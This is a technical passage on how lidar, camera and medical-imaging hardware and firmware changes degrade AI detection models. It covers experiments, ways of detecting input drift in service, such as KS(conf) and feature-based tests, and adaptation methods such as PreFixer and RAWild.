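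Many lidars space their beams more closely near the horizon, where most distant objects are. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025), a paper on labelling lidar data automatically, gives the gap between beams for one 32-beam Velodyne as 0.33° in the centre and 1.0° at the edges. At 50 m, the central spacing would put about six rows of points on a pedestrian and the outer spacing about two. So the number of beams alone is a poor guide to the data a detector will receive.

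The number of points in each row depends on how fast the lidar fires and spins. Ma and colleagues list a horizontal gap between points of 0.32° for one lidar and 0.096° for another. At 20 m, a pedestrian half a metre wide gets 4 or 5 points per row from the first and about 15 from the second. The horizontal and vertical distances between points both grow with range, so a pedestrian at 50 m gets about a sixth as many points as one at 20 m.

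### Pattern, range, noise, returns and intensity

Some Livox lidars scan along a path that does not repeat, rather than in evenly spaced rings, so successive frames hit different spots on a parked car. A detector trained on ring-patterned scans may have learned that pattern as part of a car's appearance.

Range determines which distant objects appear in the point cloud. Makers often state it for a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light, and Hesai gives 210 m for the AT128. A replacement with a shorter range may return no points from a dark car that the old lidar detected.

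Noise scatters the points in front of and behind the true surface. Ouster's *Firmware v2.0 optimizes data processing and boosts sensor performance for all sensors*, a release note from another lidar maker, gives the precision of its first OS1 lidar as ±1 cm up to 30 m and about ±5 cm at 60 m. At 60 m, the points from a flat car door would therefore be spread over a depth of about 10 cm.

When a pulse produces two echoes, some lidars report only one, while others report both. Ouster (2021) introduced full dual returns with a hardware revision called Rev 06. A detector trained on single returns would then receive extra points around foliage and the edges of objects.

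Intensity scales also differ between lidars. On the scale in Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity*, values from 0 to 100 are the percentage of light that an ordinary matt surface reflects. Values from 101 to 255 are for retroreflectors, materials such as road signs that send light straight back to its source. This upper part is logarithmic, and 255 means 864 times as bright as a perfect white surface. If a replacement lidar instead spread 0–100% evenly over 0–255, a grey wall that reflects half the light would read 128 instead of 50. On Ouster's scale, 128 means about three times as bright as perfect white, so a model trained on that scale might treat the wall as a road sign.

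The reflectivity scale can change even without a new lidar. Hesai lets users choose the scale in the lidar's settings, and its *Pandar128E3X User Manual* (2023) has an appendix on a nonlinear scale.

### The same streets through different lidars

Fang and colleagues simulated several lidars recording the same street scenes, because moving traffic makes this difficult to do with real sensors. They took detailed scans of real streets and added computer models of vehicles and people. They worked out the beam directions of six lidar set-ups from real recordings, then calculated where each beam would land. Each set-up produced 14,000 frames, half for training and half for testing, with the same scenes and labels across all six.

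They trained five detectors separately on each lidar's data. These are the mAP scores of the best one overall, CenterPoint, on four of the lidars:

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | 40 beams | 32 beams | 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

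The detector's score fell 36 points when it was moved from a 64-beam lidar to a 32-beam one. A detector trained on the 32-beam lidar scored only 56.9 on it, so about 21 of the 36 points reflect the sparser data. The other 15 were lost to the mismatch between the lidar the detector had learned from and the new one. For the move from 64 beams to 16, the same calculation attributes 30 points to sparser data and 20 to the mismatch. Retraining could recover the points lost to the mismatch, but a company that fits a cheaper lidar should expect to lose the rest unless it also improves the detector.

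Switching to a lidar with more beams can also lower a detector's score. The score of the detector trained on 16-beam data fell from 47.6 to 17.4 when it was given 64-beam data, and its pedestrian score fell from 34.4 to 5.4. Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on sparse data do about as well on dense data. Their results support this for the detector trained on 32-beam data, which lost about 6 points, but clearly not for the one trained on 16-beam data.

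The 40-beam and 64-beam lidars were almost interchangeable, which Fang and colleagues attribute to their similar vertical angles. An engineer choosing a replacement would do better to compare vertical angles than beam counts.

All five detectors lost between 34% and 48% of their score when moved from 64 beams to 32. PointRCNN, which processes individual points instead of cells, lost the smallest share, although it also started with the lowest score. Fang and colleagues nonetheless single it out as especially sensitive.

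The simulation isolates the effect of beam direction, but it omits much of what distinguishes real lidars, such as their noise and intensity scales. It also keeps the scan pattern of the Livox lidars fixed, although the real pattern changes. The real gap between two products could therefore be larger or smaller than the simulated one.

### From a robotaxi to a bus

Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), of the Japanese self-driving software company TIER IV, used a real robotaxi and a real bus in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*. The robotaxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. The bus had 40-beam and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof lidar would leave blind spots beside and behind such a large vehicle. They recorded about 21,000 frames with the robotaxi and 13,000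 with the bus, all in Japan, and labelled both sets by the same rules.

A CenterPoint detector trained on the robotaxi data scored 58.6 mAP on the robotaxi and 53.1 on the bus. The two test sets contain different scenes, so the fairer comparison is with a detector trained on the bus data, which scored 62.0 on the bus. By that measure, the mismatch cost 8.9 points. (These scores count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true one, so they are not directly comparable with those in the simulation.)

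Most of the loss concerned one type of object. These are the scores on the bus for the detector trained only on robotaxi data and for one trained on both sets:

| Object | Robotaxi data only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Truck | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Bus | 36.4 | 86.6 |
| Bicycle | 46.9 | 51.2 |
| Pedestrian | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Average | 53.1 | 64.5 |

Buses account for about 10 points of the 11.4-point difference between the two averages. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor results for buses and trucks to the different lidar set-ups, but the difference for trucks is tiny. The robotaxi data may also have had too few useful examples of buses, since adding the bus data to the training raised the score for buses from 49.7 to 66.4 even on the robotaxi. If a shortage of examples is part of the explanation, the lidars caused less than 8.9 points of loss.

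The experiment also changed the position and number of the lidars, so it measures the effect of moving to a new vehicle. If most of the performance gap came from the new viewpoints, the result would overstate the effect of replacing one roof lidar with another. Retraining on labelled data from the bus removed the gap.

### From Argoverse 2 to nuScenes

Ma and colleagues got a much lower score, 3.6 mAP, when they trained CenterPoint on one public driving dataset, Argoverse 2, and tested it on another, nuScenes. The Argoverse 2 cars carried two 32-beam Velodyne lidars, and the nuScenes cars carried one 32-beam Velodyne of a different model. According to their figures, an Argoverse 2 frame contains about four times as many points as a nuScenes frame.

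Ma and colleagues blame the lidars for the poor result, but the datasets also differ in their cities and labels. Argoverse 2 has 30 object types, which they had to convert to the 18 in their nuScenes test. A nuScenes label for a bicycle includes its rider, so a detector that had learned to mark only the bicycle would draw boxes of the wrong size. The 18 types also include rare ones, such as police officers and debris, which count as much towards the average as cars.

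Ma and colleagues compare the score of 3.6 with 25.4 for their own labelling method, which also uses camera images, so the difference isn't a cross-sensor gap either. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, where only the lidar changed, CenterPoint scored at least 17 on every lidar in the table above. The two tests measure mAP differently, but the contrast suggests that much of the failure on nuScenes had causes other than the change of lidar.

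### What new firmware can change

Ouster's release notes document firmware changes that affect which echoes become points, where those points lie and how bright they are.

Ouster's firmware update from version 1.5.2 to 1.6.0 introduced a new algorithm for detecting echoes. Ouster's *The Over-The-Air Good Life* reports 5–15% more range, with the greatest benefit for dark surfaces. Before-and-after images from the same lidar show many more points on a building 130 m away, and the road surface is visible up to 50 m instead of 45 m. A firmware update can therefore make a detector's input denser without any change of hardware.

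Firmware can also remove points or add them close to the lidar. According to Ouster's *Firmware 3.2*, that version reduces false and missing points near street signs and safety vests, so a road worker in a reflective vest may have a different outline after the update. Ouster explains that version 3.1 reduced the lidar's minimum range from 50 cm to zero, with 30 cm and 50 cm also available. At the zero setting, a robot could start to receive points from its own bumper.

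Version 3.1 also let users choose the order of the returns. Suppose part of a pulse hits a wire fence at 10 m, the rest hits a wall at 15 m, and the wall reflects more light. By default, a lidar set to report one return reports the strongest, which places the point on the wall. If someone changes the order to nearest first, software that always uses the first return will place the point on the fence instead. Both points are correct, but a detector trained on one setting may perform worse on the other.

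Other updates change the positions of the points. Level Five Supplies, a reseller, reports that version 1.13 roughly halved the range noise and made the lidar report distance in steps of 0.3 cm instead of 1.2 cm. Ouster's *Changelog* records that version 3.0.1, released in February 2023, updated the geometry used to turn beam measurements into positions.

Some networks treat a lidar frame as an image with one row per beam. Ouster's detector pixels are staggered, so software has to shift each row sideways to line it up with the others. The old shift values left the image slightly too far to the right. Ouster's *Firmware 2.4* announced new values that centre the image and warned that this could break existing code. With the new values, a network trained on the old images would receive every object slightly further to the left.

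Lidar makers have been changing intensity values through firmware for more than a decade. Roe (2013), in *Velodyne HDL32 Firmware Upgrade Adds Calibrated Reflectivities*, quotes Velodyne as saying its update would help vehicles recognise street signs and lane markers. Ouster added calibrated reflectivity in version 2.1, in May 2021. According to the changelog in Ouster's *Software User Manual* (2021), the same version reduced reflectivity values from 16 bits to 8. A program that still divided them by 65,535, the 16-bit maximum, would turn the brightest possible reading into 0.004 instead of 1, and a model would receive almost no intensity signal.

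Two lidars of the same model can also report different reflectivity while running the same firmware. Ouster's firmware version 3.2 supports an improved reflectivity calibration, but only on units calibrated at the factory with version 3.2 or later. Each lidar uses its latest available calibration by default. If a fleet operator updates its old lidars and buys new ones, its vehicles may record different reflectivities for the same wall. Ouster lets users select an older calibration, but warns that changing it can affect the readings and that they should do so only under guidance from its support staff.

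Timestamps matter because the scene moves during a scan. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds per sweep, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres. Software uses the timestamps to combine sweeps and match them with camera images, so an error of 10 milliseconds puts that car 20 cm out of place. Version 2.1 of Ouster's firmware fixed slow synchronisation with an external clock after start-up, and such an update can change how well data from a vehicle's sensors lines up early in a journey.

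Some changes are easy to notice. Firmware version 2.0 changed the data format of Ouster's older 16-beam and 32-beam lidars, and existing drivers stopped working. The changelog for Ouster's driver in ROS, a common software framework for robots, lists the driver's switch to 8-bit reflectivity as a breaking change.

Ouster's customers decide when to install an update, but they can't always avoid one. Ouster required version 2.0 for technical support because that version fixed faults that could cause sudden data loss. It stopped supporting version 2.3 because heavy vibration could make the lidar restart. In its 2021 manual, Ouster tells users not to return to an older version unless it instructs them to.

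Buying a new lidar can force a firmware update too. Ouster's current generation, Rev8, requires firmware 4.0 or later, which older lidars cannot run. Rev8 also records colour for every point. Someone who replaces a broken Rev7 lidar with a Rev8 therefore changes the sensor and its firmware at the same time, and cannot easily tell which caused a drop in accuracy.

None of these release notes gives a detector's accuracy before and after an update. A 5–15% increase in range is a much smaller change than halving the number of beams, so it would probably reduce a detector's accuracy far less than halving the beams did in the simulation. A new intensity scale could matter more, especially for a model that finds lane markings by their brightness. As with the breast phantom, a company could measure the effect by recording an unchanging scene with both firmware versions and running the same detector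 on both recordings.

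## Detecting a changed input in service

An engineer who knows about a firmware update can test the model before and after it, but many changes happen without the operator's knowledge and have to be detected in service. Version records can reveal a change as soon as the first new image arrives. Test objects, pixel statistics and the model's scores take longer to reveal one. Checking the model's outputs against correct answers takes the longest but gives the best evidence of harm.

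### Version records

Many devices write their model, software version and processing settings into each file. A program can compare these entries with an approved list of combinations tested with the AI model, and warn staff or withhold the model's output if an image comes from any other combination. In Aberdeen, such a check could have flagged the new X-ray software on the day it was installed.

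Keeping the list up to date takes work. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues collected image headers from 498 UK mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. The machines belonged to seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use, which makes 36 combinations of model and version before counting any settings.

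The settings matter because machines with the same software version can produce different images. Two Siemens machines of the same model both ran version VB41A, but one had processing settings made for its own screening centre, and their images of the same test object differed visibly in contrast. Siemens engineers had also set the X-ray dose anywhere from 80% to 150% of the standard, which changes the noise.

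Each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different part of the header, often as a string of letters and numbers without a key. In one department's archive, Hologic's field grew from 11 entries in old software to 145 in recent versions. A program that requires all 145 to match would raise alarms for harmless changes, while one that checks only the version number would miss the difference between the two Siemens machines. Some header fields were also empty, and Mackenzie and colleagues have found errors in others.

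Good records also help to correct mistakes. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the jump in recalls at Aberdeen to version 1.10 of the Hologic software, but the Aberdeen headers show that the jump followed the change from version 1.7 to 1.8.

To connect an update with a later change in results, a hospital also needs a record of what the model did. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version of every run.

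### Fixed test scenes

With a fixed test object, differences between patients or street scenes don't affect the comparison. The Aberdeen researchers suggest using breast phantoms, and UK mammography physicists already use one called TORMAM. Mackenzie and colleagues show two images of one phantom, taken five months apart on the same Fujifilm machine. The exposures were almost equal, but the machine had received new software and processing settings in between, and the second image had more contrast.

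If an AI model scores ten exposures of a phantom between 0.20 and 0.22 before an update, and ten more between 0.29 and 0.31 afterwards, the update has probably raised the scores. Physicists usually test each machine every six months, so the hospital would need an extra test after each update to catch such a change promptly.

TORMAM phantoms differ so much in construction that only images of the same phantom are comparable. They also do not closely resemble breasts, and processing that adapts to the contents of an image may treat them differently from real tissue. A phantom can therefore show that the processing has changed, but the change may be larger or smaller in images of patients.

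A vehicle camera can be tested with a printed chart under a fixed lamp, perhaps at the depot. Grey patches show changes in black level, gain or tone curve; sharp edges show changes in sharpening; and coloured patches show changes in the colour matrix. The camera test also needs a moving object to show a change of shutter. A lidar test needs a wall at a known distance and panels of known reflectivity.

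### Pixels and points

Between such tests, software can monitor ordinary images. It might record their average brightness, the share of clipped pixels and the noise in smooth areas. For a lidar, it might count the points at each distance and plot the distribution of intensities.

These figures also depend on the scene. Average brightness falls in winter, and a lidar returns fewer points on an open road than in a narrow street. Minimum and maximum values are often more informative than averages. The blogger who examined the TerraMesh satellite collection discovered that its images used two different scales by comparing the lowest pixel value in each. After Ouster's firmware reduced reflectivity from 16 bits to 8, no reading could exceed 255, whatever the lidar was pointed at.

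Comparing devices over the same period also helps rule out other causes. If ten buses drive the same route and only the two with new firmware record 10% more points, the season can't explain the increase.

### KS(conf), step by step

The simplest statistic of a model's scores is the share above the decision threshold. This was enough to reveal the step in monthly recall rates at Aberdeen. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, use all the scores instead. Their method applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a standard comparison of two distributions, to a classifier's confidence, which is its score for the class it has chosen. It works as follows:

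1. While an expert confirms that conditions are normal, run the model on many images and store the confidence scores.
2. In service, collect the scores for a batch of new images.
3. For every value between 0 and 1, work out what share of the stored scores is at or below it, and do the same for the new scores. These two curves are the cumulative distributions.
4. Find the largest vertical gap between the curves.
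5. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit.

The limit depends on the batch size *n* and on α, the rate of false alarms the operator will accept:

limit ≈ √( −0.5 × ln(α/2) / n )

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm is raised when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the stored and new scores exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of new images. This threshold is 0.136 for 100 images and 0.043 for 1,000. For example, if 30% of the stored scores and 37% of the new ones are at or below 0.8, and the gap is no larger at any other score, the largest gap is 0.07. That is enough to raise an alarm with 1,000 images but not with 100.

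The formula is accurate only when the stored set is much larger than the batch. With only 1,000 stored scores, the limit for a batch of 1,000 rises from 0.043 to about 0.061.

Sun and Lampert tested KS(conf) on five networks trained on ImageNet, with 50,000 images for the stored scores and 100,000 others for the batches. On unaltered images, the rate of false alarms matched the chosen rate. They then altered the images to imitate camera faults and changes:

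| Simulated change | Networks on which the test missed it |
|---|---|
| Blur | none |
| Weak noise (standard deviation of 5 on a scale of 0 to 255) | VGG19, NASNetAlarge |
| All pixel values halved | NASNetAlarge |
| Red and blue swapped | none, given a moderate batch size |
| Image rotated or upside down | none |
| Image mirrored left to right | all five |

The test missed the most changes on NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks. A missed change may be harmless, since a network that tolerates darker images may still classify them correctly. Sun and Lampert used no labels, so their results don't show which missed changes reduced accuracy.

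Watching for a fall in average confidence works less well than KS(conf), because confidence sometimes rises on unfamiliar images. All five networks became more confident on photographs of bobcats, which were not among their training classes. An alarm for low average confidence missed every batch of these photographs, while KS(conf) detected every batch of 1,000 with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. NASNetAlarge always predicted "window screen" for images of random black and white pixels, and was more confident on them than on real photographs.

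### Comparing image features as well as scores

Later work shows that scores alone can miss many changes of scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared a KS test on a classifier's scores with a test on image features, the list of numbers an encoder produces for each image. The feature test measures how similar images are within the old set, within the new set and between the two. If images resemble their own set more than the other, the sets differ. To judge whether the difference could be chance, the test shuffles the images between the sets many times and repeats the calculation.

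One experiment used American mammograms from six scanners and varied each scanner's share of the images. With 250 examinations of four images each, the test on scores detected 25% of the changes. The test on features detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. An encoder trained without labels on ordinary photographs was among the best, so a hospital would not need to train its own.

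The classifier in this experiment graded breast density, and its scores may have changed little because the scanner had little effect on that task, although Mia's scores in Aberdeen changed a great deal. A test on features is therefore better at finding changes in the images, but some of those changes may not affect the model's output. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how often the tests detected a change but did not measure how much accuracy the classifier lost.

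They recommend running both tests, because the test on scores was better at detecting a change in how many patients had the disease. With 1,000 images, the combination detected over 80% of nearly every kind of change they tried. False alarms stayed near the intended 5%, except on the mammograms, where they were somewhat more frequent. They cite an earlier study by Koch and colleagues, which found that tests on features were less accurate than tests on scores for photographs of the retina. The choice of encoder may explain part of this disagreement, since it strongly affected the results of the newer study.

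### ImageNet-ES and detectors for unfamiliar images

The tests so far need a batch of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes them from out-of-distribution detectors, which score each image separately by how much it differs from the training data. These detectors could in principle flag the first bad image from a new camera.

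In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues tested such detectors on real photographs. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps, and photographed each picture with the lamps on and with them off. In each lighting condition, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and then one for each of 27 or 64 combinations of gain (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images.

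A ResNet-50 classifier was right on 86.3% of the original pictures. When the pictures were photographed on a screen, it was right on 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting it reached 80.1%, so most of the loss came from the camera settings rather than from photographing a screen.

The researchers then gave the photographs to five detectors. A useful detector would accept the photographs that the classifier gets right and reject the others. The oldest, which uses the classifier's highest class score, separated the two groups fairly well. ViM, one of the newest, did not, and it accepted as normal many photographs taken on settings where the classifier was almost always wrong. Yet ViM was the best of the five at finding objects of unknown classes, the task for which researchers had developed these methods.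 Baek and colleagues conclude that progress on unknown classes may have made detectors worse at handling changes in the image.

ImageNet-ES used a single camera throughout, so its results apply more directly to new exposure settings than to a new sensor. Its follow-up collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, replaces the screen with prints and uses six kinds of lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced the follow-up and also repeated the comparison of detectors on the original collection with three classifiers. For all four detectors, the scores of correctly and wrongly classified photographs overlapped. The classifier's confidence separated the two groups better.

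A changed camera can also stop a detector from doing its original job. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied strong simulated noise, blur and other distortions to images of both known and unknown classes. They measured how often a detector ranks a random image of an unknown class as less familiar than one of a known class, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
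|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| ODIN | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ViM | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| DART | 0.96 | 0.89 |

ViM did much worse than chance at telling known classes from unknown ones. It relies on stored statistics from the training data, and the distortions made images of known classes look less familiar than images of unknown ones. DART, Lee and colleagues' method, stores no training statistics and keeps updating its estimate of what both groups look like from the incoming images. It did much better, but it adapts to a new camera without signalling the change, so an operator who wants to know about the change would still need a separate alarm.

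### False and missed alarms

A test on scores can raise an alarm because the patients have changed, even if the scanner has not. Suppose a model gives 90% of people with a disease and 10% of healthy people a score above 0.5. If the share of people with the disease rises from 5% to 15%, the share of scores above 0.5 rises from 14% to 22%. This gap of 0.08 is almost twice the limit for 1,000 images, although the model's accuracy for each group has not changed.

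Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to tell a change in the mix of cases from a change in the images themselves. Their program estimates from the scores how common the disease is among the new patients, resamples the stored images to match, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the mix of cases explains it; otherwise, the images have changed. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammography, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in the mix and 89% of changes of scanner or image source. When both changed at once, it was right in 77% of tests on chest X-rays and 79% on mammograms, even with the larger test sets.

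The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients who look different on X-rays. In the same study, a change in the proportion of women also triggered the test on features. A hospital would have to check the image headers to find out which had happened.

Monitoring can miss a change when an update rolls out gradually. If an update produces a gap of 0.10 in the scores but has reached only a fifth of the cameras, the gap across the fleet is 0.02, which takes about 4,600 images to detect. Separating the images by firmware version restores the full gap in the updated group. If nobody knows which attribute to separate by, software can search for it. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes Nazar, a system that looks for attributes shared by the inputs that phones have flagged as unusual.

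A change can spread slowly even when every device switches on the same day. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that predicted which patients might need hospital care. One of its inputs was each patient's latest result for a blood enzyme. In March 2023 the laboratory switched to a new test kit, but the old results probably stayed in the records until patients returned for another test. The monitor raised an alarm in mid-2023, and the values continued to drift for more than a year. A monitor that compared each month only with the previous one might have missed the drift, so the reference data should stay fixed until someone approves a new set.

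Frequent testing produces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, a monitor that runs once a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Lowering the rate to 0.01% per test reduces the chance to under 4% in a year, but raises the limit for 1,000 images from 0.043 to 0.070, so the monitor misses smaller changes. Testing many quantities at once also increases false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor of 22 inputs gave occasional alerts before the simulated change began.

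The formula for the limit also assumes the images are independent. A thousand consecutive video frames of one street contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs, so ordinary differences between streets can trigger the alarm. Calculating the limit by shuffling the images can allow for this if related images stay together. Roschewitz and colleagues moved all four images of an examination as one unit, and a vehicle company could do the same with whole drives. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates a separate monitor for each hospital. Each monitor calculates its limits from 1,000 reshuffles because small batches and repeated tests make the standard formula less reliable.

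A correct alarm does not always mean that accuracy has fallen. With 100,000 images, KS(conf) would react to a gap of just 0.0043 between score distributions, which may have no practical effect. Clalit's alarm was genuine, but the paper implies that the enzyme had too little weight in the model to affect its predictions much. A test that compares scores can also miss changes in predictions. If an update makes some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right, as partly happened with the phone photos, the distribution of scores can stay the same.

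### Accuracy arrives late

Checking whether a model has become less accurate requires the correct answers, which may take years to arrive. The main study in the UK evaluation of Google's mammography system waited 39 months to learn which women had cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how the team used the recall rate as a substitute when running the system on current patients.

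After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. It ranked women with cancer above those without as well as it had in the older data (0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), so the shift had mainly affected the threshold. The 0.98 is based on only 73 cancers. Recall rates also varied greatly from week to week, which would make a small shift hard to notice.

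Without a plan for collecting answers, a hospital may depend on complaints. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. The problem is greater when no doctor looks at the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI cleared.

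A sample of X-rays the AI has cleared must be large to reveal a change in how often it misses disease. If the AI normally misses disease in 1% of the X-rays it clears, a sample of 300 will contain about three misses. If an update doubles that rate, the sample will contain about six, but even at the old rate, about 8% of samples that size would contain six or more. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 misses before the update and 60 after it, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

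Some newer monitors test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm only when the model's estimated error rises too far above its normal level, and that limits false alarms over repeated checks. *WATCH* (2025) uses a main monitor that adapts to harmless shifts and a second that checks the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed, as they would with a new camera. If only the main monitor does, the relation between the inputs and the correct answers has probably changed, and the engineer should look for a cause other than the camera.

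## Adapting the images or the model to new hardware

When new hardware changes a model's input, a new decision threshold is sometimes enough, as it largely was for the mammography system in Aberdeen. That works only if the model still ranks cases correctly. Otherwise an engineer has to change the images, the model or the way the camera takes pictures.

| Remedy | What changes | Data needed from the new sensor |
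|---|---|---|
| Convert new images to the old style | an extra network in front of the model | images taken by both cameras at once, without labels |
| Train for many sensors | the model | ideally none |
| Alter old training data | the model | the new camera's position, or samples of its raw images |
| Self-training | the model | unlabelled recordings |
| Fine-tuning | all or part of the model | labelled recordings |
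| Choose camera settings to suit the model | the camera's settings | several photographs of each scene |

Only the last of these can capture light that the sensor would otherwise have missed, because the others work with what the sensor has already recorded.

### Converting new images to the old style

If two cameras differ by a known formula, such as a new black level, an engineer can write the conversion by hand. PreFixer, the method that von Stein and colleagues developed for driving networks, learns the conversion from examples:

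1. Mount the new camera as close as possible to the old one and drive. The old camera's images steer the car, and software records both cameras' images with the network's steering angle.
2. Train a converter to turn each new image into the matching old one.
3. Remove the old camera. The converter now processes each new image before the unchanged driving network receives it.

The converter has an encoder, which describes an image using a limited dictionary of learned patterns, and a decoder, which builds a new image from that description. Training reduces the sum of three errors:

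total error = steering difference + pixel difference + dictionary error

The pixel difference compares the converted image with the old camera's image. The steering difference compares the steering angles that the driving network produces from those two images. If one converted image blurs a tree and another blurs the edge of the road by the same amount, their pixel differences are similar. However, the second probably changes the steering more, so training penalises it more. The dictionary error measures how much the encoder loses by using a limited set of patterns.

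The old camera and the old network supply the training targets, so nobody has to label the images. But the converter also learns to reproduce the old network's mistakes.

Von Stein and colleagues simulated four camera changes:

| Change | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheye lens | 50° field of view | 75° field of view |
| Shallower depth of field | in focus to 1,000 m | in focus to 100 m |
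| Higher resolution | 192 × 108 pixels | 480 × 270 pixels |
| Lower resolution | 192 × 108 pixels | 96 × 54 pixels |

They did not simulate new colour filters, a different shutter or a retuned ISP. They also tested each change separately, although a real replacement usually brings several at once.

The simulated car drove ten unfamiliar 100-metre stretches of road, 25 times each. It could complete all ten with the old camera. These are the average distances it covered with the new ones:

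| Remedy | Range across the four changes |
|---|---|
| PreFixer, trained on 50,000 image pairs | 87.2–93.0 m |
| Existing conversion software, chosen for each change | 84.4–90.0 m |
| Fine-tuning the driving network on 50,000 new images | 71.8–82.5 m |
| Retraining the network on old images altered to look new | 37–64 m |

PreFixer did best but did not fully restore the old performance. A small shortfall in this table can represent serious failures, because a car that completes eight of the ten stretches and leaves the road halfway along the other two still averages 90 metres.

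With 5,000 pairs, PreFixer still equalled or beat the chosen software for three of the four changes. The exception was the fisheye lens, which bends different parts of the image by different amounts. Using this lens, the car drove 24.2 metres further with 50,000 pairs than with 5,000.

Training the original driving network took 7,596 minutes, or more than five days. Training a converter took less than four hours with 5,000 pairs and between 811 and 4,340 minutes with 50,000. According to the paper's abstract, PreFixer takes at most half as long to train as a new network, but the slowest converter, for higher resolution, took 57% as long as the original network.

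The converter also adds about 7 milliseconds per image, which was acceptable because the simulated camera took a picture every 67 milliseconds. But the converter performs several hundred times as many calculations as the small driving network, which could be too many for a vehicle's computer.

A converter can't restore detail that the new camera never recorded. The low-resolution camera has a quarter as many pixels as the old one, so the converter has to fill in the missing detail from patterns in its training images. It can usually draw a plausible road edge, but it may remove a small object or invent one, and the picture would still look normal. The steering difference gives little protection against errors with rare objects, because few training images contain them. Von Stein and colleagues leave rare features to future work.

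A company would have to test the converter and the driving network together on the road. If it later updated the network, it would have to repeat the tests and perhaps retrain the converter, which had learned from the old network's steering. The company would also need a working old camera to collect the paired images. Paired lidar scans are harder to record, because the two devices can interfere with each other.

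### One model for many sensors

PreFixer needs a separate converter for each new camera, so a manufacturer that uses many sensors may prefer one model that works with all of them. In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) developed an object detector for raw images with this aim. They first showed that an ordinary detector's accuracy fell sharply when they changed the colour of the light, the exposure or the bit depth of its raw test images.

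RAWild adds a small network that adjusts each image before detection. Its input is the image and a summary of how bright the pixels are in each colour. From these it calculates a tone curve for each colour. The curve's ends stay at black and white, and the network moves the points between them. With two movable points, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the curve turns a pixel value *t* into:

new value = 3(1 − t)²t·p₁ + 3(1 − t)t²·p₂ + t³

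If the points are at 1/3 and 2/3, the curve changes nothing. If the network raises them to 0.6 and 0.9 for a dark image, a value of 0.10 becomes 0.17 and a value of 0.50 becomes 0.69.

The network then corrects colours region by region, using different corrections for bright and dark pixels. Liu, Chang and colleagues limited these corrections to prevent an unusual image from triggering an extreme one. The network can multiply a colour only by between 0.37 and 2.72, and it can mix in only about 5% of each other colour.

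They trained and tested several methods on mixed collections of raw photographs. These are the mAP scores:

| Photographs | Raw images without adjustment | Best earlier method | RAWild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon and Canon cameras | 60.6 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Three phones and an astronomy camera | 25.4 | 26.0 | 35.3 |

RAWild's 9-point lead on the second collection shrinks to 1.1 points when the boxes are judged more strictly. The scores above count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half. When the required overlap is three-quarters, RAWild scored 13.4 and the unadjusted raw images scored 12.3. RAWild therefore found more objects, but it placed few of the additional boxes precisely.

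Most of the test images came from sensors that also supplied training images. One phone, the OnePlus 5T, appears only in the test images of the original collection, but Liu, Chang and colleagues do not report its score separately. Their results therefore show that one detector can learn several sensors, but not how well it would work on a new one.

To cover more sensors, RAWild also simulated cameras that don't exist. It generated plausible variations on the measured colour sensitivities of 28 real cameras, with different lighting, exposure, noise-free colour leakage between channels and bit depth. The objects stay in the same place in each image, so the old labels remain valid. RAWild beat the best earlier method by about 7 points on simulated versions of one low-light collection, but by less than 1 point on two others.

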